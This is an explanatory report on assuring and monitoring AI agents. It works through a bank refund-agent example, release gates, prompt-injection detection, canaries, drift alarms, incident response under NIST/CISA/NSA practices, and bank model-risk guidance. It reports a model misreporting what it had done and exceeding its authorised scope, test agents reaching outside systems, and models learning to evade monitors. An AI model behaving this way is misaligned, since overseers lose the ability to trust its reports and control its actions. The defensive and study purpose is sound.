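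Outsiders have begun to test some of the claims. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Because evidence could disprove either claim, they are more useful than a general statement that training is safe. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

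### A release that OpenAI stopped

On the day it published the guidelines, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned for October. Internal tests had found that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse at staying within its authorised scope, carrying on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools when doing so could be unsafe.

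Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports, however, that the model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles. If OpenAI had averaged the results into one score, the gain in persistence could have hidden the loss of control.

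It is less clear who made the decision. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. Neither account names the person or committee responsible.

OpenAI's published procedures don't settle it either. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that under the company's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and management decides. But the framework may not have governed this decision, because the capabilities it tracks are biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and don't include dishonesty with users or exceeding authorised scope (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

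The press accounts also give no test scores, no number of attempts and no definition of the bar. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI set the bar before it saw the results. The cause isn't public either, though OpenAI said it would investigate. It hopes to train the same underlying model further, so a successor may face similar tests. To judge a later pass, readers would need to know whether the bar had changed and how many versions had failed in between.

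### Can statistical evidence support a safety claim?

In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote for a software engineering conference, Shaw (2026) argues that the statistical foundation of LLMs can't support the hard assurances that safety engineering needs. A generative model makes predictions, so engineers can make only probabilistic claims about its results. Safety engineers traditionally divide a system's requirements into precise specifications for its parts, then check each part as they assemble the system. Different suppliers may build the parts, each relying on the others' specifications. Shaw cites the safety engineer Philip Koopman, who argues that machine learning, being probabilistic, breaks this process.

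Shaw goes too far in calling the statistical basis of machine learning "unsound", because the 0.99% bound follows mathematically from the validator's assumptions. The weak point is the assumption that real attacks resemble the sampled ones, which fails as soon as people share an attack message that works. Even if that assumption held, the validator couldn't run enough tests for a harm as serious as the account leak. Shaw's objection is therefore strong when a measured rate is the only protection against a severe harm.

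One reply is that limits outside the model can provide the hard assurance. Tan cites Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), who hold that when engineers can only weakly assure a component, the design should compensate, for example with a strongly assured guard that checks the component's actions. The bank's payment service is such a guard because it enforces its limits regardless of what the model writes.

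Two of Shaw's own examples show where this reply can fail. In the first, a computer controlled a chemical reactor and was required to leave all "controlled variables" as they were if a fault occurred. The system engineers meant the reactor's temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought it meant settings such as the position of the catalyst valve. A fault occurred just after the program had opened that valve. The program left it open, as the programmers intended, and the reactor overheated. The bank could make the same mistake if the risk owner uses "refunds" for any money the agent gives away, while the programmer counts only payments through the refund function. A proof of the function would not reveal the misunderstanding.

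In the second example, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration file in July 2024, causing outages on 8.5 million Windows systems. According to Shaw's summary of the company's first analysis, CrowdStrike had validated its last code release in February and had released only data since then. The bank's cap may also be a number in a configuration file. If someone types 20,000 instead of 2,000, the code still does what the engineers proved, but the limit is ten times what was intended. Changes to that number therefore need a second person's approval, just as changes to the code do.

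The reply also doesn't cover harms that code can't recognise. For refunds of fees that customers owed, the bank relies on the measured rate within the cap, which is reasonable when each mistake costs at most $200. It would not be reasonable for an agent that gives medical advice if the agent could kill a patient with one wrong sentence that no program could reliably detect. The case for release would then depend entirely on statistical evidence, and Shaw's objection would be hard to answer.

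Shaw wants engineers to decide how much confidence each important property needs rather than demand perfect correctness. She notes that detecting and fixing a problem is sometimes cheaper than preventing it, and the bank's $6,000 estimate relies on that trade-off. She also proposes recording each property's name and value, how credible the value is and where it came from. The bank could use this format to keep the proof of the cap, the measured 0.99% and an employee's judgement in one file without treating them as equally certain.

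### How release gates fail

Some release gates are ineffective because people change the pass criteria after they see the results. Suppose 5 of 1,000 attacks succeed, which puts the 95% upper bound slightly above the 1% limit. The product owner points out that at 90% confidence the bound would be about 0.9%, so the agent would pass. Either confidence level would have been defensible before the test. But if the bank picks the lower one afterwards, the developers learn that they can negotiate after a failed test. Someone who thinks the requirement is too strict can propose a change for the next version.

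A developer can also reserve the right to change its thresholds. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase. Announcing such a rule in advance is better than improvising one, but a competitor's release is not evidence that OpenAI's own model is safe.

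Common standards could reduce that pressure. In InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI proposes that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set capability threshold. The company leaves open how to enforce this. It would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't verify the values it has published for its own models. A developer that calculated its own score could keep a model below the threshold by changing the calculation.

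Exceptions can also outlast the reasons for them. The bank's 30-day exception for false account numbers was meant to give the validator time to finish her test. If she is busy with version 8 by then and nobody checks the date, the exception continues, and after three years the expected loss could reach $54,000. The deployment software should switch off the function on day 31 unless she has entered a passing result. If the risk owner wants another 30 days, he should have to sign again and explain the delay.

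The remaining failure is that the person who accepts a risk may not bear the loss. If the head of product accepts the risk of undeserved refunds that another department pays for, she benefits from an early launch without paying for the mistakes. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, uses the 1986 Challenger space shuttle launch to argue for vetoes. The engineers could advise against the launch but couldn't stop it, and the people who decided were under political pressure. The post claims that a veto would have prevented the launch, which is plausible but not certain, because managers can also pressure an engineer with a veto to approve.

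The bank can charge refund losses to the budget of the executive who accepts them. It can't do that with account data, because much of the harm falls on customers who never agreed to the risk. The risk owner should therefore not be able to waive the rule that the agent opens only the customer's own account.

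## Watching, changing and retiring the system

Suppose the risk owner grants the 30-day exception and version 7 goes into service. His acceptance of undeserved refunds ends early if the bank finds four of them in one month. Somebody has to look for them, because the payment service records them in the same way as deserved refunds.

### What to log

Ordinary security monitoring covers networks, computers and logins. Participants in a NIST workshop warned in May 2026 that it may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A successful attack on the refund agent looks normal in this monitoring, because a logged-in customer sends a message and the payment service makes a permitted refund.

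For each conversation, the bank should therefore record:

- the customer's messages and any outside text the model read, such as attachments and payment references
- the versions of the model, instructions, code and tools, with the model's settings
- every request the model made to a tool, including refused ones
- the payment service's decisions and the reasons for them
- the time of each event

Refused requests give early warning that the model is misbehaving or that someone has misled it. If the payment service refuses a $500 refund requested by the model, the bank gets this warning without losing any money. The payment service should write its own log, in a place the agent can't reach. An executive of the security company Mitiga makes this point in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, arguing that an agent's account of its own actions is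 an unverified claim.

These logs also hold whatever customers told the bank about their finances. MeriTalk reports that the workshop's participants saw a conflict between keeping prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. The bank could keep the full text for 90 days, then keep only the versions, tool requests and decisions, unless investigators need more.

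### Why rare attacks defeat good detectors

The bank now adds a detector that reads every message. It catches 95% of hostile messages and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Of the month's 100,000 messages, 100 are hostile. The detector flags 95 of these and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so employees receive 1,094 alarms, of which 8.7% are real. At five minutes per alarm, checking them takes 91 hours a month, and because most are false, employees may stop reading them carefully.

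The share of alarms that are real is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of messages that are hostile, s the share of hostile messages the detector catches, and f the share of honest messages it wrongly flags. Since π is only 0.001, improving s hardly helps. A detector that caught every hostile message would raise the share of real alarms from 8.7% to 9.1%. Reducing f from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

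A second check on the flagged messages has much the same effect as lowering f. Suppose it keeps 80% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones. Employees then see 126 alarms, 76 of them real, but the two checks together miss 24 hostile messages instead of five. The second check has to make different mistakes from the first. If it used a similar model and kept half of the false alarms, only 13% of the remaining alarms would be real. In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published practices for incidents involving AI agents. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* reports that they advise using several monitoring models, ideally from different families.

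The bank could also narrow the trigger to messages that lead to a refund. Suppose the agent pays 601 refunds a month, one of them undeserved. If the detector examines only those conversations, it raises about seven alarms.

| What employees review | Items a month | Undeserved refunds or hostile messages among them | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every alarm from the detector | 1,094 | 95 hostile messages | 91 |
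| Alarms that pass a second check | 126 | 76 hostile messages | 10.5 |
| Alarms on conversations that led to a refund | 7 | Usually the one undeserved refund | 0.6 |
| Every refund, without a detector | 601 | One undeserved refund | 50 |

The third row may be optimistic, because a message that misled the agent's model may also mislead the detector. Checking every refund takes less time than reviewing the detector's 1,094 alarms and doesn't depend on the detector. The bank could reasonably check all refund alarms plus a random half of the other refunds. It would still want the full list of flagged messages to write new tests, but nobody has to read it every day.

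A canary is an even narrower trigger. The bank creates an account that belongs to no customer and raises an alarm if the agent opens it. No honest conversation should lead the agent to open it, so almost every alarm is worth investigating. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the three agencies recommend canaries for detecting agents that have gained access outside their intended limits. But a canary can't detect refund fraud, because the fraud doesn't involve the invented account.

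Monitors need testing too. Prompt injection can manipulate an LLM that reads hostile messages to classify them, and the agencies advise operators to assume that a monitored model's output may contain attacks on the monitor. The people using the monitor can also fail. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes how CISA's testers broke into two organisations' networks at their request. One security team never noticed them, while the other caught and isolated the first intrusion. The bank can check whether its own team would notice an attack by sending a few known attacks through the live system without telling the staff on duty.

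### Alarms on counts

One undeserved refund doesn't show that anything has changed, because the bank expects about one a month. If such refunds occur independently at an average rate of one a month, the number in a month follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of four or more is

1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6) = 1.9%

Even so, with the risk owner's limit of four, the bank has about a 20% chance of at least one false alarm over a year. With this limit, the bank is also slow to detect moderate changes. If the true rate rises to three a month, the count reaches four in only 35% of months, compared with 73% if the rate rises to five.

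The calculation assumes that the bank finds every undeserved refund. If employees check a random half of all refunds, they would find one every two months on average, and four or more would turn up by chance in fewer than 0.2% of months. The alarm would then almost never sound, even when it should. Three or more would turn up by chance in 1.4% of months, so the bank should lower the limit to three.

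### Drift and repeated looks

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour that makes earlier test results less reliable. Suppose the bank introduces a new overdraft fee in March. Honest customers start asking about it, fraudsters invent stories about it, and none of the validator's 300 messages mentions it. Her 0.99% bound was correct for the attacks she sampled, but the agent now receives different attacks.

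The bank can detect some drift from simple totals. With 600 refunds a month, it should see about 140 a week, and chance would rarely move that figure by more than about 25. If the agent pays 190 refunds one week, something has changed. To narrow down the cause, an engineer reruns a fixed set of old messages. If the agent handles them differently than before, the system has changed; otherwise, the customers or the fees probably have.

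An analyst who tests for a change every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Testing daily would raise that chance further. Sequential methods set a limit on false alarms that holds however often the analyst tests.

One such method compares two explanations of the record so far, a rate of one undeserved refund a month and a rate of three. After t months with N undeserved refunds, the record is

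3^N × e^(−2t)

times as likely at the higher rate. The bank raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 20. If the true rate stays at one a month, the chance that the ratio ever gets that high is at most 1 in 20. Three undeserved refunds in the first three days give a ratio of 22, so the bank doesn't have to wait until the end of the month. Four spread over the whole first month give only 11.

This method reacts slowly after a long quiet period. After a year with 12 undeserved refunds, the ratio is about 0.00002. If the rate then tripled, the ratio would take roughly eleven months to reach 20. A variant called CUSUM keeps the ratio from falling below 1, which shortens the wait to a little over two months, but the bank loses the lifetime guarantee and has to accept occasional false alarms. CUSUM is probably the better choice for an agent that will run for years.

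Someone has to decide which refunds were undeserved before any of these counts can be made, and that takes time. Banerjee and Raju, whose own proposal follows, describe prediction-powered risk monitoring, which combines many automatic labels with a few correct ones and still limits false alarms.

### CENTRY: estimating risk continually

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a probabilistic model that updates its estimate of an AI system's risk after every interaction. They define risk as expected harm:

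R = Σ L(ω) p(ω)

Here p(ω) is the probability of an outcome ω and L(ω) is the harm it causes. They divide R among three sources (the datasets, the hardware and the model) and give each a budget it should not exceed.

CENTRY observes only the system's inputs and actions. Before each interaction, it predicts what will happen. It then calculates its "surprise", the negative natural logarithm of the probability it had assigned to what happened. An event given a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.7, and one given 0.1% has a surprise of 6.9. CENTRY uses these observations to update four hidden estimates. One changes quickly and follows the current interaction, while the other three change slowly and represent the risks from data, hardware and model. When a slow estimate passes its threshold, CENTRY can restrict the part it identifies as the source, for example by withdrawing a dataset.

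Banerjee and Raju support the design with 28 theorems and an illustrative example. One theorem limits false alarms by showing that, if the threshold is d standard deviations above the normal level, the chance that a single check exceeds it is at most ½e^(−d²/2). At three standard deviations this is 0.56%, so a system that checks once a minute could produce up to eight false readings a day. Another theorem shows when intervention reduces risk on average. If an effective intervention lowers total risk by one unit, and risk can otherwise grow by up to three, interventions have to work at least 75% of the time.

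The theorems can't show whether the bank's interventions work that often, and Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that this has to be established separately for each deployment. Their limit on the delay before detection is weaker than it sounds, because it assumes that the new level of risk is already known. They also don't claim that behaviour alone can always reveal which of the three sources caused a problem.

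For the refund agent, the choice of risk sources matters more than the mathematics. The three-part version leaves out tools, human oversight and the setting in which the system runs, though Banerjee and Raju allow for adding them. The bank's worst risk came from a login with too much access, which none of the three parts covers. A well-written fraudulent message may also cause little surprise, because it resembles an honest one. The bank could adopt a separate budget for each source of risk, but it should keep counting refunds.

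### What to test again after a change

A test result holds until something it depends on changes. Changing the model therefore invalidates the measured rates but not the test results for the $200 limit, which don't depend on the model.

| Change | Tests to repeat | Results that still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights or settings, including retraining | Poisoning checks on any new data, both measured rates, the automated attacker, and tests on honest messages | Payment limits and credential tests |
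| Written instructions | Both measured rates, the automated attacker, and tests on honest messages | Payment limits and credential tests |
| A new tool or wider permission | The threat model, tests of the permission, and both measured rates with attacks that use the tool | Payment limits, if the tool can't move money |
| A new source of text, such as customers' emails | The threat model, and attacks placed in that source | Payment limits and credential tests |
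| The payment service's code or the number that sets its cap | The proof, the boundary tests and the test with simultaneous requests | Measured rates, if the model sees the same tools and replies |
| A library | A scan and the fixed test set, plus the measured rates if the library handles text the model reads | Usually the rest |
| Supplier or hosting | Access, logging and shutdown tests, plus everything listed for a new model | Proofs of code that moves unchanged |

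The risk owner may also have to sign again. When his acceptance lapses after six months, the validator should measure the rates with new attacks.

Urgent repairs can't always wait for a full test. Suppose a maintainer announces a serious vulnerability in the attachment library. The bank could run the fixed test set the same day and install the repaired release with the daily refund cap lowered from $2,000 to $500. The bank then restores the cap when the validator has finished.

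A model hosted by a supplier is harder for the bank to control, because the supplier may replace it with a newer one under the same name and the bank's repository will show no change. The contract should give the bank a fixed, dated version and enough notice of its withdrawal to test a replacement. Suppliers may also hold the technical records that an investigator would need. According to ExecutiveGov, the workshop's participants wanted contracts to include audit rights, prompt notice of incidents and commitments to provide evidence.

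The bank should check whether the model has changed, regardless of what the supplier promised in the contract. It can send the same 300 messages every night and compare the agent's decisions with those of the night before. A few will differ by chance. If six usually differ and 20 differ one night, the supplier has probably changed something. Employees should then handle refunds until the validator has tested the model again. The bank may be unable to go back to the old model, since only the supplier has it.

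### Attack or uninstructed action

Suppose the sequential alarm sounds on a Saturday morning because employees have found three undeserved refunds since Thursday. A fraudster may have discovered a phrasing that gets the agent to grant them, or the agent may have started refunding a certain fee to everyone who mentions it, without being asked.

The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published on October 16, 2026 distinguish control incidents, where the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, where it is the target. According to National Law Review, they define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on its task or on human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, so actions caused by prompt injection or a planted backdoor count as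 instructed. The two kinds of incident can overlap, as when an agent acting on its own breaks into someone else's system. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but didn't.

The distinction helps investigators, who look for an attacker in the first case and for a fault in the training or instructions in the second. It is less useful on Saturday morning, when nobody knows the cause. The TechRadar article objects that the definition leaves out injected and backdoored agents. This omission matters less if an organisation already has a plan for cyberattacks, but the bank should still use one alarm and one shutdown procedure for both cases and classify the incident later.

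The agencies wrote mainly for developers who train or test highly capable agents, though they note that the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy them. The practices are voluntary. Applied to the bank, they look like this:

| Stage | Practices | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Prepare people and procedures | Narrow permissions, an off switch, drills |
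| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and protect the monitors | Logs, counts, canaries, planted attacks |
| Respond | 5. Preserve and analyse evidence. 6. Stop the activity | Copies of logs and versions, refunds switched off |
| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting | A rebuilt agent and a replay of the incident |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with those affected. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly | Letters to customers, legally required reports, published lessons |

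NIST's plans for its general guidance follow a similar division. Its current incident response guide, SP 800-61r3, covers cybersecurity incidents in any organisation. MeriTalk reports that NIST Internal Report 8621, which summarises the May workshop, proposes adapting the guide to AI. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. NIST also plans to look at its log-management guidance. It has set no deadlines, so the bank has to write its own plan now.

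### From the alarm to the restart

The operations engineer on duty first switches off refunds. She also revokes the agent's credentials for the payment service, because isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can reach several connected services. If other agents at the bank use the same model, she checks them for similar behaviour and pauses them if necessary. She can leave account explanations running if the logs show that only refunds are affected. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that an organisation that can't tell how far an incident extends may suspend far more than it needs to.

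Before anyone repairs the agent, the security engineer copies the evidence, including the model file, instructions, settings, logs and refused requests. Restoring version 6 first could overwrite the only record of what version 7 did.

Finding the cause may take many attempts, because a model can respond differently to the same message. If the fraudster's phrasing works 10% of the time, a single replay will usually fail, which could make the report look mistaken. The investigator needs 29 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the phrasing work at least once. The agencies recommend that people verify the key facts and that models from a different family cross-check them. A model from the same family might share the fault it is supposed to find.

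The developers then repair the weakness, and the validator replays the incident, first as it happened and then with new wordings and stories, to see whether the new controls catch it. The engineers rebuild the agent from verified files and issue new credentials. They test the monitors, the logs and the off switch before the restart. The security engineer and the risk owner must both agree to resume, and the risk owner records the risk he is accepting.

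If developers retrain a model after an incident by penalising it whenever a monitor catches unwanted behaviour, the model may learn to evade the monitor instead of stopping the behaviour. The agencies therefore advise developers to recover in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect.

Several developers had such incidents in 2026, when agents under test reached systems outside the test. The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which involved an outside party. Anthropic mainly blamed its test software and operational failures. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left its test machines connected to the internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. One named person should be responsible for that connection and check it before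 every run, whichever company supplies the machines. The companies were also slow to detect, confirm or report incidents. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm one. If the bank had been the outside party, its 90-day logs would have left it six days to investigate after a delay like OpenAI's and no time after one like Google's. It should probably keep the log of who accessed what for at least a year, since that log contains much less private information than the conversations do.

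### Retirement

After three years, the bank replaces the refund agent. The operations engineer first finds out what depends on it. She searches the logs for every program that has called the agent in the past year, because a search of only the last week could miss a report that runs once a quarter. Some dependencies won't appear in the logs at all. For example, the fraud team may have trained its own detector on the agent's decisions, and that detector will become less accurate as those decisions grow old.

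She announces a shutdown date and switches the agent off for one day beforehand, while it is still easy to restore. If the complaints department finds that its forms no longer load, it has time to fix them.

On the final date, she revokes every credential the agent ever held, including those for test copies and for the version the bank kept for rollback. She then tries each one to confirm that it fails. A forgotten login is more dangerous after retirement than before, because nobody is watching the logs of a system that is supposed to be off. The agent's web address and inbox also need an owner, since customers will keep writing to them. If the bank let the address expire, a fraudster could register it and answer those customers.

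The data engineer decides what to delete and what to archive. The bank may need the refund records and the signed risk acceptances for years, in case a customer disputes a decision or a regulator asks about one. It may also need a working copy of the model to explain an old refund. The archive needs the same protection as the customer conversations used to train the model. She encrypts it, gives it a deletion date and names the person who holds the key. Destroying the key on that date makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including any in backups she overlooked.

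Copies outside the bank are harder to remove. A model supplier may have stored customers' messages, and a contractor may still have a test set on a laptop. The bank can ask them to confirm in writing that they have deleted the data, but it usually can't check. Limiting those copies in the contract, before sharing any data, is better.

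## Frameworks that try to join the three practices

The bank worked out its process for a single agent. A bank with fifty agents, or one that buys them from suppliers, would rather start from a published framework. Several exist, and each would have given the bank a different part of what it built. Four questions bring out the differences:

- Does the framework assign the work to roles?
- Does it specify engineering controls, such as a narrow credential or a cap in code?
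- Does it require measured failure rates, with a statement of how uncertain they are?
- Does it set out how a decision to release, restrict or stop the system follows from the evidence?

### How NIST's documents fit together

NIST's documents on AI range from broad aims to specific controls. The broadest, the AI Risk Management Framework (January 2023), covers every kind of AI risk, including accidents and unfair treatment, and divides the work of managing risk into four functions. "Govern" includes documenting who is responsible for what. "Map" means working out what the system is for and what could go wrong. "Measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers what to do about the results, including whether to go ahead with the system at all. NIST asks for test methods that include measures of uncertainty, which is unusual in a framework of this kind, but it leaves organisations to set all the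 numerical requirements themselves.

The second document, NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (IR 8596, 2025), is usually called the Cyber AI Profile. It adds guidance on AI to the outcomes in NIST's general security framework, the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0. These are outcomes that any organisation should aim for, such as knowing what equipment it has and being able to recover from an attack. The profile has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and countering attackers who use AI. The refund agent belongs in the first, since Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* lists customer service among the examples for that area.

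The control overlays are the most specific documents. An overlay is a set of controls selected from SP 800-53 and adapted to one kind of system. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, which US federal agencies have to use and other organisations may. NIST started the AI overlays after participants in a workshop on the Cyber AI Profile gave feedback. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes them as implementation-focused.

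The bank's old login, which gave access to every account, shows how the levels connect. Under the AI Risk Management Framework, someone must be accountable for the risk of that access. Under the CSF, the bank should aim for permissions that follow least privilege. SP 800-53 turns that aim into a control, AC-06, which an auditor can check. The overlay explains what AC-06 means for the parts of an AI system that ordinary software lacks, such as a training pipeline. SP 800-218A complements these documents with practices for developing the software.

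Of the three AI documents, only the broadest is finished:

| Document | Latest version | What NIST planned next |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | Final, January 2023 | (already in use) |
| Cyber AI Profile, IR 8596 | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | A fuller public draft in 2026 |
| AI control overlays, IR 8605 and 8605A to D | Outline of one overlay, January 2026 | Public drafts of the first two volumes by June 2026, all volumes final in 2027 |

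NIST took comments on the profile until January 30, 2026. The project's page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

The overlays are further behind. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, but by January 2026 it had moved the date to between April and June 2026. When NIST renamed the project COSIS on October 20, 2026, the project page still had only the January outline and the August 2025 concept paper. The volume on agents, which the bank needs most, is planned last, and the 2027 completion date depends on NIST's resources.

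### Least privilege as an overlay control

The outline that NIST (2026) released for its January workshop covers predictive AI, meaning models that classify or forecast. Its two examples are a model that predicts when machines will need repair and a model that screens job applicants. To build the overlay, NIST matches the attacks in Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53, marks the controls that an organisation should already have, and tailors them to the example.

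This is how the entry for AC-06 would apply to the refund agent:

| Field | Entry in the outline | Meaning for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Already in the standard set of controls? | Yes, in the set for moderate-impact systems | The bank should already apply least privilege to its ordinary systems |
| Lifecycle stage | Continuous | It checks permissions during training, deployment and maintenance |
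| Assumption | The AI system may share the organisation's existing system for managing identities and access | The agent's identities go into the same register as employees' logins |
| Tailoring | Changes to the explanatory discussion only | The requirement stays the same, with advice on how to apply it |
| Attacks addressed | Two kinds of poisoning | Nothing about a misled agent that misuses its tools |

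NIST advises organisations to identify the minimum access that people, services, models and pipelines need. It suggests giving separate identities to the training pipeline, the service that runs the finished model and the monitoring programs, and restricting each service account to particular datasets, model files and machines. It also expects the permissions to change over the lifecycle.

For version 7, the training pipeline could read the 20,000 conversations and write one model file, but could not access live accounts. The live service could read the signed model file but not change it. The monitor could read logs but not issue refunds. When training ended, the operations engineer would revoke the pipeline's access to the conversations. An auditor could then compare the list of permissions with the live credentials and would immediately see the login that opens every account.

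The outline doesn't assign anyone to keep the list, so the bank has to add that this is the solution architect's job. It also uses the word "continuous" without giving an interval, so the bank has to decide whether to compare the list with the credentials every night or only before each release.

AC-06 is typical of the 11 controls that NIST worked out as examples. All 11 have new discussion text but no new requirements. Only one, vulnerability scanning, has a suggested value, which is to scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation sets. Discussion in SP 800-53 explains a control without adding to what it requires, so an organisation could arguably ignore the AI advice and still meet the control as written.

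SA-15(01), the control on quality metrics, comes closest to a release gate. NIST does not expect organisations to deploy a model that fails the metrics they have defined, and those metrics can include resilience to known attacks. The bank could use its 1% limit with 95% confidence as a metric. Another bank could use "passes the supplier's test suite" and satisfy the control equally well, because NIST specifies neither a rate nor a method for computing one.

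For the control on unauthorised commands, NIST suggests checking incoming data for system commands much as organisations identify SQL injection. The overlay for agents should not carry over this advice. It may work for sensor readings, but for a language model it repeats the comparison with SQL injection that David C warned against.

In the overlays, NIST also assumes that an organisation already has a risk management process and has implemented the full set of controls for moderate-impact systems, though it plans to revisit this assumption. A large bank may meet these conditions, but a start-up that followed only the overlay would miss ordinary security measures, such as patching its servers.

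### Model risk management in banks

Banks combined statistics, independent review and risk decisions long before language models were connected to payment systems. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on models such as those that forecast loan defaults or value securities. A bank can lose money because a model is wrong, or because people use a sound model for something it wasn't built to do. The supervisors called both dangers model risk and expected someone independent of the developers to validate each model.

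The current guidance keeps the three parts of validation. Reviewers examine whether the model's design and assumptions make sense, compare its outputs with what later happened, and monitor it in use because customers and markets change.

Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 loans will default within a year, and 260 do instead of 200. Defaults are not independent, since one factory closure can ruin many borrowers in the same town. If they were, chance would rarely move the number by more than about 28, and the model would probably be too optimistic. The reviewer has to allow for a wider range, just as the validator couldn't count ten wordings of one attack as ten independent attempts. The bank then decides whether to adjust the model, rebuild it or make fewer loans based on its predictions.

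This method gives bank supervisors a regular comparison of predictions with outcomes, which most AI security frameworks lack. It works well for loans because the bank eventually sees the outcome of every loan. It is harder to apply to undeserved refunds because an employee has to find them first, and because attackers, unlike most borrowers, change their methods when one stops working.

Banks also had to decide which of their tools counted as models. The OCC's handbook on the subject, as IBM's *The evolution of OCC expectations for model risk management* describes it, defined models by the uncertainty in their estimates, in contrast to tools that follow fixed rules. The handbook also warned against neglecting important tools that fell outside the definition. IBM's example is a program that sorts customers into groups by similarity. A bank might not call it a model, but could do a lot of harm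 by using it to rate customers' risk. (IBM dates the handbook to August 2022, but the number of its bulletin, 2021-39, points to 2021.)

### What replaced SR 11-7

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the SR 11-7 guidance with SR 26-2. The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

The new guidance ties the amount of work more closely to risk. A model's inherent risk depends on its complexity, assumptions and data. Its materiality depends on what the bank uses it for and how much relies on it. The bank may only need to record that an immaterial model exists and watch for changes, but it should test and review a material one much more. The agencies also want banks to consider the combined risk of their models, because several models that share the same data or assumption can fail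 together. Fifty agents built on one language model would carry this risk too, but the guidance doesn't cover them.

Validation normally comes before first use, but the agencies accept that a bank may need to use a model sooner to meet an urgent business need. In that case, the bank should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The 30-day exception for false account numbers follows the same logic.

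SR 26-2 addresses three of the four questions well. It calls for clear responsibilities, effective challenge and comparison of outputs with outcomes, and it links poor results to adjustment or redevelopment. It has little on engineering controls, leaves the performance thresholds to each bank, and doesn't explicitly call for confidence bounds.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, leaving banks to choose suitable controls under their general risk management. The agencies also state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with the guidance, though they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

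*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, accepts that SR 11-7 did not fit language models but criticizes the agencies for removing it for those models without a replacement. It predicts that examiners will keep asking about the models anyway. The article also cites the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress and concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, although it was labeled guidance. That act determines what agencies must submit to Congress, so the conclusion doesn't show that banks were legally required to follow every line of SR 11-7. But banks had good reason to treat it as more than advice, and they have less reason to treat the new guidance that way.

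The agencies knew about the gap. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) describes an OCC report from that spring that lists data poisoning and unsettled validation methods among the challenges of advanced AI. The three agencies planned to ask the industry how banks manage model risk when they use AI.

### The OCC's examiner framework

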